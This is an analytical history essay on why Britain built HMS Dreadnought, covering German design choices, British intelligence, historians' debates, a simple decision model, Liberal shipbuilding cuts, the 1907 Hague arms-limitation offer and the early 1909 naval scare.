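The Germans soon dropped the plan after learning that the *Lord Nelson* class would carry ten 9.2-inch guns, because they expected the next British class to be more powerful still. Some of the new designs had twelve 8.3-inch guns in two-gun turrets. Others had eight 11-inch guns, four in two-gun turrets at the ends of the ship and four in single turrets along the sides. On 18 March 1905 the Kaiser chose the design with eight 11-inch guns. Fisher's committee was reporting on the *Dreadnought* that same month, and the Admiralty had not disclosed its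 design to anyone outside.

Brooks is therefore right about the designs the Kaiser approved up to early January 1905. His explanation of what changed them holds only if the Germans' estimate of what the next British battleship might be counts as news of the *Dreadnought*. They could hardly have had the design itself, which the committee was still settling. Wright relies on a 2015 study by Dirk Nottelmann, who thinks the *Lord Nelson* class provoked the first German all-big-gun designs. Wright also writes that the Imperial Naval Office had been looking at such ships since 1904. That is hard to reconcile with Brooks's account, unless the early studies were only preliminary and never reached the Kaiser.

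By September 1905 the German designers had replaced the four single-gun turrets with two-gun turrets, which gave the ship twelve 11-inch guns. The Kaiser approved a design of this kind on 4 October, two days after Portsmouth laid the *Dreadnought*'s keel. He approved the final version in April 1906.

Even without the *Dreadnought*, Germany would probably have moved to eight 11-inch guns in the ships it planned for 1906. These ships would have been more modest than the *Dreadnought*. With single turrets on the sides, they could have fired about six heavy guns in one direction. They would have had piston engines, because the German construction department thought in 1905 that turbines did not suit heavy warships, and because Parsons's company wanted a royalty of a million marks for each engine. Tirpitz would also have had to persuade the Reichstag to pay for larger ships and probably for a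 wider canal. He might not have tried in 1906 without a British ship to cite.

The claim that Germany would have built such a ship "anyway" is also misleading. In early 1905 its designers gave up their plans for a ship with medium guns because of what Britain was already building and what they guessed it would build next. The *Dreadnought* soon took those British choices much further.

### What the Admiralty knew

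The Admiralty was well informed about France and Russia, and what it knew gave it little reason to hurry. Seligmann quotes many of the attachés' reports in *The Franco-Russian Naval Threat*. In September 1900 Rear Admiral Reginald Custance, the Director of Naval Intelligence, read a set of them and concluded that the Russian navy was "an artificial production incapable of standing up against a prolonged struggle at sea". He later wrote that Britain should not try to keep the Russian Black Sea fleet out of the Mediterranean, since the British wanted the chance to destroy it. Captain Charles Ottley, who became Director of Naval Intelligence in 1905, had reported in 1903 that the new French navy minister, Camille Pelletan, wanted to avoid fleet battles altogether. Pelletan delayed by years the battleships his predecessor had ordered. Russia built so slowly that two battleships it ordered in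 1903 did not enter service until 1911.

A navy with this information could not reasonably have expected France or Russia to produce a revolutionary battleship soon. What the Admiralty knew about Germany is harder to establish. Wright suggests only that Fisher may have known about the German studies. In any case, by November 1904 Fisher had asked Watts for a fast battleship with guns of one size, while the design favoured in Berlin still had four 11-inch guns. He would have learned from an accurate report at that time that the Germans were building something like the *Lord Nelson*.

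Ross thinks it inconceivable that Fisher, a gunnery enthusiast, had not read Cuniberti and Poundstone. Fisher very likely had read them, but he would have learned from their articles only that the idea was public. Wright mentions a report by Charles Bos, a member of the French Chamber of Deputies, who thought existing battleships far too slow. Fisher reprinted it in his second volume of policy papers. The report dealt with the French estimates for 1906, so it influenced the argument over X4 but came too late to influence the *Dreadnought*.

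Two later remarks suggest what the Admiralty thought of the competition. Fisher complained that the *Dreadnought*'s 21 knots did not give "much margin over what may be achieved in battleships of foreign powers". He clearly expected foreign ships to get faster, as any admiral would. But according to Ross, the members of his committee thought in January 1906 that, after Russia's defeat, only Germany was likely to pose a threat in the near future, and that the *Dreadnought* was already a sufficient match for German battleships. They do not seem to have feared that Germany was about to overtake them.

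Brooks concludes that Fisher based his policy on inaccurate intelligence, but intelligence about foreign designs may have played little part in it. If Fisher did believe in late 1904 that Germany was close to an all-big-gun ship, he was wrong, although the belief became nearly true four months later for reasons he could not have foreseen.

### Historians on why Britain went first

Historians long saw the *Dreadnought* as Britain's answer to Germany. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Admiral Sir John Fisher* (1942) reflects the older admiration for Fisher, describing a navy that neglected gunnery practice because firing dirtied the paint. Marder developed this view into a scholarly argument. He asked in 1940 whether the ship was a blunder or a work of genius, and answered in Fisher's favour in his later history. In his account, Fisher saw the German danger, modernised the navy in time and chose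 a type of ship that Britain could build faster and more cheaply than anyone else. Marder also held that such a ship was inevitable because other powers were making similar plans.

Marder knew Fisher's letters better than anyone of his generation, but he could not see some important papers. Wright explains, in another article for Navy General Board, that the government kept cabinet and defence committee papers closed for fifty years, and that the Admiralty later tried to keep Marder out of its files because he was a foreigner. Nobody fully indexed Fisher's own papers, some 6,000 items, until 1968. Marder may also have read Admiralty files that officials have since destroyed, so later historians cannot assume they know more.

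His account combines two separate claims. Fisher quite possibly wanted a stronger fleet because of Germany, but it does not follow that German plans for a similar ship forced him to build the Dreadnought, and the dates are evidence against that.

Among the revisionists, as historians call the scholars who challenged Marder, Jon Sumida argued in 1989 that the need to save money led Fisher to the battlecruiser. Nicholas Lambert argued in 1999 that it also led him to the submarine. In their view, Fisher planned this cheaper fleet for use against France and Russia, and he was counting on a calculator that the inventor Arthur Pollen was developing. It would let a thinly armoured ship hit its enemy from a distance before the enemy could hit back.

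The preference for cruisers in the 1905–06 estimates supports the view that the ships rivals had already built mattered more than any battleship they might build next. So does the danger that Fisher had faced in the Mediterranean. From 1890 France built fast armoured cruisers to attack British trade, starting with the *Dupuy de Lôme*, a ship of 6,500 tons that could make 20 knots. British ships carried more than half of the world's seaborne trade, and French officers hoped that a few successful raids would cause panic in the insurance market. The British navy had to counter these cruisers.

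In *Naval History by Conspiracy Theory* (2015), Matthew Seligmann objects that the revisionists treat inconvenient documents as propaganda and explain missing ones as a cover-up. Only about two per cent of the Admiralty's registered files survive, so gaps are normal. The Admiralty's indexes also list the files it later destroyed, and Seligmann insists that anyone who alleges a cover-up should use them to show that the missing papers once existed. His main example is the war plans of 1907, which Lambert calls a smokescreen. George Ballard, the officer in charge of the plans, was among the navy's best strategists and believed they were workable. They depended on battleships to fight the German fleet, and Fisher put the newest battleships in a Home Fleet based at the Nore, facing the North Sea.

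This weakens the claim that Fisher meant to do without battleships in home waters. It is less useful as evidence about 1905, because Russia had lost most of its fleet in the meantime and Fisher often changed his mind. Seligmann's work on naval intelligence suggests that Germany already worried Fisher when he took office, but that doesn't mean he expected it to get an all-big-gun battleship soon.

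Charles Fairbanks offered a simpler explanation in 1991. He argued that Fisher wanted guns of one size because they saved money on ammunition and made shooting more accurate, and that he wanted these benefits in cruisers as much as in battleships. He dismissed foreign competition as a cause. Ross thinks this goes too far, given how public the idea was by 1903, but Fairbanks's explanation fits the dates better than any other. Fisher already wanted guns of one size before Bacon, according to Naval Gazing, persuaded him to change from 10-inch to 12-inch guns.

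Brooks is the harshest critic of Fisher's policy. He accepts that it had some successes and that dreadnoughts may have been inevitable, but he judges it too risky, insufficiently thought out and unnecessary. He thinks another class of improved pre-dreadnoughts would have kept Britain safe and served its interests by delaying the next round of building.

Ross replies that beside the *Invincible*-class cruisers, another slow battleship with four 12-inch guns would have looked obsolete before it was finished, and the navy would have learned nothing from building it. This is a good answer to anyone who would have cancelled only the *Dreadnought*, but not to a critic who would have held back the cruisers too. Britain would have had to hold back both, because three large turbine ships with uniform armaments would have revealed the idea just as surely.

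Ross's own theory is that the *Dreadnought* was a demonstration ship, which would also make foreign plans a minor cause of the decision to build it. If he is right, Fisher did not intend to start a competition in battleships.

### The policy of waiting

Brooks's alternative was close to what the Admiralty had done for decades. Ross (2010), in *Four Lessons That the U.S. Navy Must Learn from the Dreadnought Revolution*, describes how the late Victorian navy deliberately built cautious designs in batches and relied on Britain's shipyards for its security. British-built or British-owned ships carried 80 to 90 per cent of ocean trade, and the yards that built them could also build warships more cheaply and much faster than foreign yards. If another navy introduced something useful, the British could study it and have a better version at sea in greater numbers before that navy had finished its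 own programme.

The best-known example is from 1859, when France launched *Gloire*, the first seagoing armoured battleship. Britain was already building *Warrior* in reply, a larger and faster ship with an iron hull, and soon had more armoured ships than France.

The policy worked only if the Admiralty heard about a new type early, judged it correctly and had room in its yards. Hearing early was not very difficult with battleships. Parliaments had to vote the money, and William White, criticising the secrecy around the *Dreadnought*, pointed out that nobody could hide so large a ship from professionals. Judging the ship would have been easy too, since British officers had been studying the same idea since 1902.

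Building times suggest that Britain could have waited for the Americans without great risk. If the Admiralty had ordered its first all-big-gun ship after the Americans laid their keels in December 1906, and started building the following spring, the ship would have been finished in the spring of 1909 at the normal British pace of two years, before the *South Carolina* was ready in 1910.

Germany would have left Britain much less time to respond. It had planned to begin its new class in 1906, and it later completed the *Nassau* in a little over two years, about as fast as a British yard working normally. If the Admiralty had waited for Germany to start building, the first German ship might have been at sea some months before the first British one. Britain would still have had a large majority of pre-dreadnoughts, and a few all-big-gun ships could not have fought the whole British fleet. The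 danger would have come from a delay of several years, which British yards were well able to prevent.

Gun turrets might have been the tightest limit. Wright notes that the new two-gun mounting that entered service in 1907 had taken several years to develop. If the Admiralty had meant to wait, it would have had to design its turrets in advance and perhaps order some, which it could have done without revealing a new ship.

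Politics was a more serious obstacle. Ross accepts that Britain was far enough ahead to have stopped building battleships for a while. But the yards needed regular orders to keep their plant and skilled workers, and the government caused an outcry in both Houses in July 1906 when it cut a single battleship. A First Lord who kept ordering an older type while newspapers printed drawings of a better one would have had to explain that choice every spring.

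### When going first pays

A calculation with invented numbers shows why the speed of British shipbuilding matters so much to this argument. Let S be Britain's loss when its existing fleet becomes obsolete, D the extra loss if a rival has the new ship first, and p the chance that a rival builds it if Britain waits.

If Britain goes first, it loses S for certain. If it waits, it loses nothing when no rival moves, and S + D when one does, so its expected loss is p(S + D). Going first is better only if S is less than p(S + D), which means:

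p > S / (S + D)

Suppose S is 10 and D is 15, because being second is very dangerous. The threshold is 10/25, or 0.40, so Britain should go first even if it thinks a rival is somewhat more likely to hold back than to move. If British yards can catch up quickly, D might be only 2. The threshold then rises to 10/12, or 0.83, and Britain should wait unless it thinks the chance that a rival will move is above 83%.

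By this rule, Fisher's decision looks fairly sound. The United States had authorised two ships in March 1905 and Japan had begun building another by May, so the chance that some country would build an all-big-gun battleship within a few years was close to 1, above either threshold. Anyone who thinks the decision was a mistake has to show that the rule leaves out something important.

It leaves out the benefit of delay. Battleships wear out and fall behind, so a fleet that becomes obsolete in 1909 has given four more years of service than one that becomes obsolete in 1905. If waiting reduces the loss from 10 to 6 and D is 2, Britain loses at most 8 by waiting and 10 by going first. In that case, it should wait even if it is sure a rival will build the ship.

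The rule also treats the rival's behaviour as fixed. Going first shows a rival that the ship works, gives its navy minister an argument for more money, and removes the old fleet that he had no hope of matching. Let R be the extra loss to Britain because its own ship makes the rival build sooner or build more. Going first now costs S + R, and the condition becomes:

p > (S + R) / (S + D)

Let R be the harm from provoking the rival and D the harm from being second. If R is 5 and D is 15, the threshold probability rises from 0.40 to 0.60. If D is only 2, the threshold is 1.25, and since no probability can exceed 1, going first cannot be worthwhile. The same is true whenever R is at least as large as D.

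Another omitted point in Fisher's favour is that the *Dreadnought* was a better ship for the money, whatever other navies did. If cheaper ammunition, better shooting and higher speed were together worth more than S, Britain should have built it even if no rival was about to build one. Fairbanks's explanation leads roughly to this conclusion, which defends the decision without relying on the claim that rivals would have built such a ship anyway.

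Historians disagree most about how much the *Dreadnought* strengthened the German challenge. The German design of March 1905 suggests that the effect was smaller than Fisher's critics suppose, because Germany was already moving beyond four heavy guns. Herwig even thinks that the *Dreadnought* and the *Invincible*, together with Fisher's other reforms, blunted the challenge. Sondhaus, by contrast, sees the new type as Germany's chance to mount a stronger one.

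The evidence about D is better. Critics have long accused Fisher of erasing Britain's existing naval advantage, but according to 1914-1918-online, Britain never lost its lead and had 29 dreadnoughts and battlecruisers to Germany's 17 when war broke out. Fisher's defenders use these figures to argue that going first did no lasting harm. The figures also show how fast Britain could build when it had to. Since it built this lead after giving up most of its old advantage, it could probably have made up a delay of a few months as well.

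## What the new ship changed, 1906–1908

How much of its old advantage Britain gave up depends on how one counts the ships. On 27 July 1906, five months after the *Dreadnought*'s launch, members of Parliament tried several methods and could not agree whether Britain met the two-power standard even in pre-dreadnought battleships (Hansard, *Navy Estimates, 1906-7*, 1906).

### The older fleets in numbers

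Arthur Lee, a Conservative who had been a junior Admiralty minister until the previous December, started from the official return, which listed 61 first-class British battleships, built and building, against 58 for the next two powers together. Lee thought eleven of the 61 were obsolete and eight more nearly so. He preferred Lord Brassey's yearbook, from which he took 49 British ships against 51. Carlyon Bellairs, a Liberal and former naval officer, took 51 British ships from the same book, against 41 for France and Germany. Both men left out the *Montagu*, which had run aground in May, and Lee also left out the *Renown*. About 50 is a fair figure for the British pre-dreadnoughts.

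Germany had 24 battleships of the old type, about half as many as Britain, including the four old ships of the Wörth class. Sondhaus counts 30 German battleships built and building at the end of 1907, five of them of the new type. That leaves 25 of the old type, nearly the same number, but he seems to include large cruisers and leave out the Wörths.

The next table counts dreadnoughts and battlecruisers, mostly from the dates in Sondhaus's list.

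| End of year | British, built and building | German, built and building | British, finished | German, finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1905 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1906 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1907 | 8 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 1908 | 10 | 9 | 4 | 0 |

Sondhaus himself gives Britain nine ships at the end of 1907, because he dates the start of the *Collingwood* to February 1907, which is almost certainly a year too early. The Admiralty had told Parliament that it would start the ships in the *Collingwood*'s programme late in the financial year, and it began the two sister ships in December 1907 and April 1908. The table also omits the German *Blücher*, a large cruiser that the British counted as a battlecruiser and the Germans did not.

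### What an older battleship was still worth

Lee told the Commons that the *Dreadnought* had more than twice the gun power of any existing battleship and had discredited them all. Three days later Lord Cawdor, the former First Lord, told the Lords that each of the new ships equalled at least two of the best afloat, and that it was no use counting out-of-date ones (Hansard, 1906). Bellairs thought one was worth three of the Majestic class. All three men wanted a larger programme or feared a smaller one, but the *Dreadnought* could indeed fire twice as many 12-inch guns to one side as a *Lord Nelson*.

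The two types were also hard to use together. Ships in a line keep to the speed of the slowest, so a dreadnought among pre-dreadnoughts lost about three knots. Lee therefore wanted whole squadrons of the new type, and he expected the first country with a fleet of them to command the sea. His concern about mixing was justified at the Battle of Jutland in 1916, where Germany still used six pre-dreadnoughts and they slowed the rest of its fleet.

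But an older ship lost its value only when it had to face a newer one. Until Germany had dreadnoughts at sea, Britain's 50 pre-dreadnoughts faced only other pre-dreadnoughts, and the *Dreadnought* added to their strength. If we accept Bellairs's estimate that one new ship is worth three old ones, a country with P pre-dreadnoughts and D new capital ships has a strength of roughly P + 3D.

| | Britain | Germany | Ratio |
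|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-dreadnoughts only, 1906 | 50 | 24 | 2.1 |
| With new ships finished by the end of 1908 | 50 + 12 = 62 | 24 | 2.6 |
| With new ships finished by the end of 1910 | 50 + 30 = 80 | 24 + 15 = 39 | 2.1 |
| With new ships built and building, end of 1908 | 50 + 30 = 80 | 24 + 27 = 51 | 1.6 |
| New ships only, built and building, end of 1908 | 10 | 9 | 1.1 |

Britain's lead over Germany in ships ready to fight grew at first, then returned to its starting level by 1910. This calculation slightly overstates Britain's lead, because it ignores retirements and Britain had more old ships to retire. Even so, the claim that Britain had made its own fleet obsolete was not yet true. But anyone who shared Cawdor's view that older ships no longer counted, and looked at the ships under construction at the end of 1908, saw a British lead of one ship.

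The *Dreadnought* also reduced the value of Germany's existing battleships. Germany had 20 fairly modern pre-dreadnoughts, and the newest five, the Deutschland class, had not yet joined the fleet when the *Dreadnought* was launched. Germany was still ordering pre-dreadnoughts in 1905–06, when Britain ordered the *Dreadnought* and three battlecruisers.

### The critics and Fisher's answer

Some early critics claimed that firing eight 12-inch guns at once would damage the ship or even sink it. According to HistoryNet, the gun trials of 18 October 1906 did no damage, and sailors eating below decks hardly noticed the firing.

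The political objections were harder to answer. Edward Beauchamp, a Liberal, complained that whenever Britain laid down the most powerful ship in the world, other countries copied it and tried to build a slightly better one. He doubted the argument that they would build such ships whether Britain did or not, because France and Germany would first have to enlarge their harbours and docks. That work was expensive, as he expected, but both countries built the ships anyway.

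Arthur Balfour had been prime minister when the Admiralty ordered the ship. As leader of the opposition, he feared that it might force Britain into spending it could otherwise have avoided. If four such ships together were almost invulnerable, as their designers hoped, Britain would have to build them as fast as any two other powers combined. Campbell-Bannerman, his successor as prime minister, agreed. He said the ship had "undoubtedly set the pace for other nations" and that Britain might have been relatively stronger without it. Neither was a neutral judge, since Balfour was arguing for more ships and Campbell-Bannerman was blaming his predecessors, but both conceded the point within a year of the keel-laying.

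Lee tried to show that Britain was already behind. He counted seven British ships of the new type, against six French, three German and three American. But the French ships had mixed armaments, and one of the German ships was the *Blücher*, whose largest guns were 8.3-inch. Without the French ships, Britain's seven outnumbered the German and American ships combined.

Fisher replied to his critics that the *Dreadnought* had paralysed the Germans. He told King Edward in 1907 that Germany had not begun a battleship or a large cruiser in the eighteen months up to that March. He was right about the battleships, since German yards started none between the last of the Deutschland class in 1905 and June 1907.

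### Germany's pause and the Novelle of 1906

British ministers noticed the German delay early but underestimated its length. Lord Tweedmouth, the new First Lord, told the House of Lords in July 1906 that Germany "for the first time has failed to fulfil her programme", as Hansard records. The delay was already more than four months, and he had heard that morning that Germany would not start the first of its two new battleships until September. Germany began both in the summer of 1907, more than a year late.

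In *The Race with No Finish Line*, a study of how great powers compete for control of a region, Skold (2023) writes that the *Dreadnought* caught Tirpitz so off guard that he nearly resigned, and that he had to stop building, work out Fisher's design and then improvise a new programme. It is doubtful that he needed to work out Fisher's design, since the Kaiser approved a ship with twelve 11-inch guns two days after the *Dreadnought*'s keel was laid. Sondhaus attributes the delay in German building to improvements in the German design, which fits these dates better. Even so, the *Dreadnought* probably contributed to the delay, because it gave the Germans a strong reason not to rush into building an inferior ship.

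Tirpitz also needed money for larger ships. The Reichstag passed his Novelle in May 1906, soon after Germany's diplomatic defeat over Morocco. Germany had challenged French control there, but at the Algeciras conference that spring Britain backed France, and Austria-Hungary was the only great power to support Germany. The defeat made it easier to argue that Germany needed a stronger navy.

The Novelle raised the planned number of large cruisers from 14 to 20, added 48 torpedo boats and allowed for bigger battleships, but kept the number of battleships at 38. Hansard's *House of Commons* (1910) lists the resulting fleet, due in 1920, as 38 battleships, 20 armoured cruisers, 38 small cruisers and 144 destroyers. The Reichstag now agreed to pay for the bigger battleships, which would be dreadnoughts. The extra cruisers had little to do with the *Dreadnought*.

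### The Nassau class and the Kiel Canal

The four Nassaus displaced nearly 19,000 tons each, about 6,000 tons more than the Deutschlands. Each had six two-gun turrets arranged in a hexagon, one at each end of the ship and two along each side. Only four turrets could fire to either side, so two were always idle in a normal battle. Each ship also kept twelve 5.9-inch guns and could make about 20 knots, one less than the *Dreadnought*.

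Skold says that the Germans expected their new ships to cost twice as much as the old ones. The *Nassau* cost about 37 million marks and the *Deutschland* roughly 24 million, so the actual increase was closer to half. This was still far more than the increase in Britain, where the *Dreadnought* cost a tenth to a fifth more than a *Lord Nelson*. Britain was already building large battleships and needed only a small increase in size. The Germans had kept theirs small, partly to fit the Kiel Canal, and now had to pay for the extra size all at once.

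Germany also had to pay to widen the Kiel Canal, because the new ships were too big for it. The work began in 1907 and finished in June 1914. Bellairs had estimated the cost at £10 million, enough to build five or six *Dreadnoughts*. For nearly five years after the *Nassau* was completed in October 1909, Germany's best ships had to go round Denmark to move between the Baltic and the North Sea. Fisher thought the canal so important that he predicted war soon after it was ready, which he expected to be in October 1914. War began that August, though it had other causes.

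The *Blücher* was a more embarrassing waste, because this cruiser, one of Germany's three large ships of 1906–07, was outclassed before it was finished. According to a well-known story, Fisher let the Germans believe that the *Invincible* would have medium guns, so they gave the *Blücher* medium guns too. Skold calls the story apocryphal and thinks Tirpitz probably had the correct information but could not yet match the British armament. Germany started its first real battlecruiser, the *Von der Tann*, in March 1908.

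### A lead of nearly three years

Britain finished the *Dreadnought* in December 1906, two years and ten months before Germany finished its first ship of the new type, the *Nassau*, in October 1909. In battlecruisers the gap was two and a half years, from the *Invincible* in March 1908 to the *Von der Tann* in September 1910.

Measured from keel-laying to keel-laying, Britain's lead was much shorter, at twenty months. The other fourteen or so months came from the speed at which Portsmouth had built the *Dreadnought*, which Britain did not repeat. Its next three battleships took an average of 27 months to build. By the dates in Sondhaus, Germany's four Nassaus averaged 31 months, and the two quickest took 27.

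In the 1906 debate, George Bowles, a Conservative, said that Germany needed three and a half years to build a dreadnought and Britain two, so Britain could safely wait eighteen months before answering one. Balfour replied that fast building depended on organisation and was not a permanent British advantage. He said German gun factories were as good as any in Britain, and German yards would build just as quickly once they thought it worthwhile. The Nassaus proved Balfour right almost immediately. Skold's figures for German yards, 42 months normally and 35 in a rush, are similar to Bowles's and also too high for the Nassau class.

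Campbell-Bannerman forecast that no other power would have a dreadnought until 1909, when Britain would have four and the others two. He was right about the date and slightly too cautious about the numbers. By the end of 1909 Germany had finished two dreadnoughts, while Britain had at least four, plus three battlecruisers.

### The Liberal cuts

When the Liberals took office in December 1905, they provisionally accepted the Admiralty's existing policy, Cawdor's plan for four large armoured ships a year. The following month they won a huge majority, and many of their members had promised to spend less on arms and more on social reform.

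In July 1906 Edmund Robertson, who spoke for the Admiralty in the Commons, announced that Britain would order three dreadnoughts that year instead of four, two ocean-going destroyers instead of five and eight submarines instead of twelve. This cut the cost of the programme from about £9.3 million to £6.8 million, with most of the saving in later years. In 1907–08 Britain would order two dreadnoughts, and add a third only if the coming conference at The Hague failed to agree on reducing armaments. It would also start building them late in the year to show good faith.

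The opposition asked what had changed since November, when the same admirals had thought four ships necessary. Tweedmouth answered that foreign building had slowed. France would complete its six battleships at a rate of one a year instead of two, finishing at the end of 1912. Russia had cut its spending on new ships by £2.5 million, and neither France nor the United States had laid a new keel. Ministers said that the Sea Lords had recommended the reduction themselves and had asked that Parliament be told. Lee replied that naval officers had to adapt their advice to political circumstances and would resign only over something disastrous.

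The admirals may have been sincere. In late 1907, Fisher still saw no case for more than two capital ships in the next year's estimates. Dropping a ship was not unusual either. Hansard's *Shipbuilding Naval Policy* records a later government speaker saying that in every year from 1903–04 to 1906–07, ministers had substantially reduced the programme they first announced. Cawdor himself had dropped one of five armoured ships in 1905. The Liberals, however, kept cutting. They ordered three ships in 1906–07, three more in 1907–08 after the Hague conference failed, and two in 1908–09. Cawdor's plan would have produced twelve over those three years, four more than Britain ordered.

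Cutting shipbuilding was a reasonable use of Britain's lead, as long as the government could see when that lead was running out. A country three years ahead can spend less for a while and still be safe. But each cut affected the fleet about two years later, when the ships would have been ready, and by then Germany might have changed its programme.

### The offer before the Hague conference

Tsar Nicholas II proposed the first Hague conference, held in 1899, partly to limit armaments, but it produced only a resolution on the subject. Campbell-Bannerman wanted the second conference, in the summer of 1907, to take up the question again, and he made his case on 2 March in the *Nation*, a Liberal weekly. He argued that the burden of armaments had grown since 1899 while disagreements between the powers had become fewer, according to *Hague Conference*, a press cable in Papers Past, New Zealand's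 archive of old newspapers. He was also convinced that other countries saw British sea power as no threat, so it need not prevent a halt or a temporary truce in naval building, according to an extract in The Spectator for 26 October 1907.

On the day the article appeared, Britain had seven dreadnoughts and battlecruisers built or under construction, and Germany had none. An immediate halt would have suited Britain very well, because it would have left Germany with a fleet of pre-dreadnoughts half the size of Britain's and no means of catching up. Campbell-Bannerman does not seem to have meant the proposal as a trick, and he was cutting his own programme at the time, but a German could reasonably have suspected one.

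Most of the surviving German comment treated the offer as a trap. Te Aroha News' *Sir Campbell-Bannerman and Armament Limitation* (1907), another New Zealand report, described the German newspapers as suspicious and hostile. In April, Ernst Bassermann, leader of the National Liberals in the Reichstag, said that England wanted to force Germany either to look like a disturber of the peace or to accept an arrangement that put it at a disadvantage. He added that Germany would take no dictation about its armaments, The Spectator (1907) reported on 20 April.

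Bernhard von Bülow, the German chancellor, was more polite. He told the Reichstag on 30 April that the governments behind the proposal meant well, but that Germany had looked for a workable formula and found none, according to The Spectator's *News of the Week* (1907). The Spectator (1907), in a leading article in the same issue, thought Berlin had calmly decided to accept the blame for refusing, and that Campbell-Bannerman should have saved his arguments for the conference, since everyone knew proposals to limit arms aroused suspicion.

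Germany opposed the proposal, and by March Russian officials were working against it too. The New Zealand Herald's *The Hague Conference* (1907) reported this from St Petersburg, and Russian newspapers cited German policy as their reason. By July Britain was asking only that the conference repeat the resolution of 1899. The Auckland Star's *The Hague Conference* (1907) reported that the German delegate said the matter was not pressing and that France regarded it as academic. After the conference, The Spectator concluded that Britain's position at sea was "a bar to any and every proposal for the arrest of armaments".

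The British offer had a second weakness, which Balfour had pointed out a year earlier. Ministers told foreign governments that the cuts proved Britain's good faith, but told Parliament that the fleet would still equal any two others combined. Foreign governments could read both statements, and the cuts were not much of a concession if they did not weaken Britain.

Tirpitz may have taken British restraint as a sign of weakness. Sondhaus thinks Tirpitz's chief mistake in these years was to believe firmly that a Liberal government would be neither willing nor able to pay for a fleet large enough to stay ahead of Germany's. The cuts of 1906 and 1907 could only have encouraged that belief. Germans could therefore see the diplomatic offer as a trick and the smaller British programme as weakness, and neither view gave them a reason to slow down.

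### The Novelle of 1908

In November 1907, a few weeks after the conference closed, the German government published a new Novelle. It lowered the replacement age for battleships from 25 years to 20 and provided more money for each ship. The 20 large cruisers would now be battlecruisers, so Tirpitz's planned fleet contained 58 capital ships. The Reichstag passed the law early in 1908.

The shorter lifetime had a lasting effect on the rate of building. Under the old rules, replacing 38 battleships every 25 years and 20 large cruisers every 20 years required an average of 38/25 + 20/20, or about 2.5 new ships a year. Replacing every ship after 20 years raised the average to 58/20, or 2.9. Once the fleet was complete, Germany would have to keep building about three capital ships a year without any further vote on the fleet's size.

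Germany was to increase its building rate sharply, beginning four capital ships a year (three battleships and a battlecruiser) from 1908 to 1911, then two a year from 1912 to 1917, for a total of 28. Tirpitz never meant to let the rate fall to two. He planned to ask for another Novelle when the time came, as his memoirs confirm. The naval budget rose from £13.9 million to £17 million in one year, after growing by about £1 million a year.

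Germany would probably have adopted this programme even if Britain had offered nothing and kept to four ships a year. Tirpitz had sought a fleet of about 60 capital ships for years, and the London press expected nearly every German party except the Social Democrats to vote for the law. The deepest British cut, to two ships, could not have caused the programme, because the Admiralty proposed that cut in December 1907, after the Germans had published their plan.

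The *Dreadnought* influenced the law more than the Hague offer did. The new ship had made a 25-year life for battleships look absurd, which helped Tirpitz replace his oldest ships early with dreadnoughts. British restraint probably mattered more to what he expected the new building rate to achieve. Four German ships a year would only stop the gap from widening if Britain also built four, but would close it quickly if Britain built two.

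### Did the ship help Germany or hurt it?

Sondhaus argues that the *Dreadnought* gave Germany a chance to catch up with Britain. The figures for ships of the new type are consistent with this: at the end of 1908, Britain had ten built or under construction and Germany had nine. Germany could not have come so close in pre-dreadnoughts within three years, because it would have had to build more than 20 ships just to match the British total.

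Skold takes the opposite view, that the ship ruined Tirpitz's plans "at a stroke". The ship gave Britain a temporary technical lead, and British yards had a lasting advantage because they could build a ship of any given quality more cheaply than German ones. Tirpitz had to pay for larger ships and a wider canal, and the money was hard to raise because Germany relied mainly on taxes on goods and its nobility firmly opposed inheritance taxes. The cost and the delay were real, but the claim that Germany could not bear them is hard to support from these years, because the Reichstag paid for the larger ships in 1906 and voted for more in 1908.

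Neither verdict takes enough account of what Britain did after 1905. By the end of March 1909 it had begun twelve dreadnoughts and battlecruisers, and Germany had begun ten. If the Liberals had kept to Cawdor's four a year, Britain would have begun sixteen. Tirpitz might have asked for more ships in reply, though he would have had to find the money and the yards for them. The *Dreadnought* made it possible for Germany to nearly catch up in new ships, but Britain's own cuts were a major reason the gap was so small.

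## The naval scare of 1909

The Liberal cuts had rested partly on the belief that British yards worked faster than German ones and could always catch up. In the autumn of 1908 the Admiralty heard that Germany had placed some of its 1909 contracts early, and came to believe that German yards could now build as fast as British ones. By July 1909 the government had committed to eight capital ships in one programme, after ordering two the year before.

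### German yards and Krupp

Britain had no secret service until the end of 1909, and the navy had only £500 a year for secret work. Seligmann, in *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare*, shows that the Admiralty relied mainly on its attaché in Berlin, who toured the shipyards with German permission. In October 1906 the attaché, Commander Philip Dumas, reported that six yards could each finish an 18,000-ton battleship within two years if the German navy told them to hurry. According to Hansard, Reginald McKenna, First Lord since the spring of 1908, told the Commons on 16 March 1909 that Germany had 14 slips big enough for a dreadnought and three more under construction. He said he thought there had been one or two at most two years earlier. He was probably exaggerating the increase, since German yards had begun four dreadnoughts in the summer of 1907.

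A battleship's guns and turrets took longer to make than its hull. Krupp, the arms company that supplied most of the German navy's heavy guns, spent more than 28 million marks enlarging its works at Essen between 1903 and 1908. Dumas went there in August 1907 and learned that Krupp was building two workshops of 22,000 square metres each. In July 1908 Captain Slade, the Director of Naval Intelligence, concluded that with this new plant Germany could begin eight or nine battleships a year and finish them in two and a half to three years. Two months earlier the Admiralty had put Britain's limit at six a year.

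These reports caused little alarm at first. They described what Germany could build, and the Navy Law still provided for only four ships a year.

### The early contracts

In late July 1908 attachés in Berlin began to hear that Germany would start a ship ahead of its programme. Dumas, the British naval attaché, was about to leave his post. He later wrote that in early August he had told the Admiralty that the Germans were starting ships early to give their yards work during a trade depression. Fisher gave McKenna almost the same explanation ten days later. The Admiralty therefore had an innocent explanation for the early orders from the beginning.

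On 13 October the *Berliner Tageblatt* reported that the German navy had already awarded contracts for two battleships of the 1909–10 programme, which it was not due to order until April. Dumas's successor, Captain Herbert Heath, confirmed the story and reported in November that material was being gathered for the ships. He also learned that the navy could apparently carry unspent money over into the next year, so it did not need to wait for a vote. The Schichau yard at Danzig repeatedly refused to let him in, which he took as a sign that it was hiding something.

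In February 1909 the Admiralty turned to Sir Trevor Dawson, a former naval officer who ran the gun and shipbuilding business of the arms firm Vickers. Blohm und Voss in Hamburg let him into the commercial part of its yard, where he could see that the firm had started no unknown warship, though it seemed to be preparing material for one. Schichau turned him away, so he walked out on the ice in front of its yard. From there he saw that a small cruiser had left its slip and that the yard had begun the keel of a large battleship in its place.

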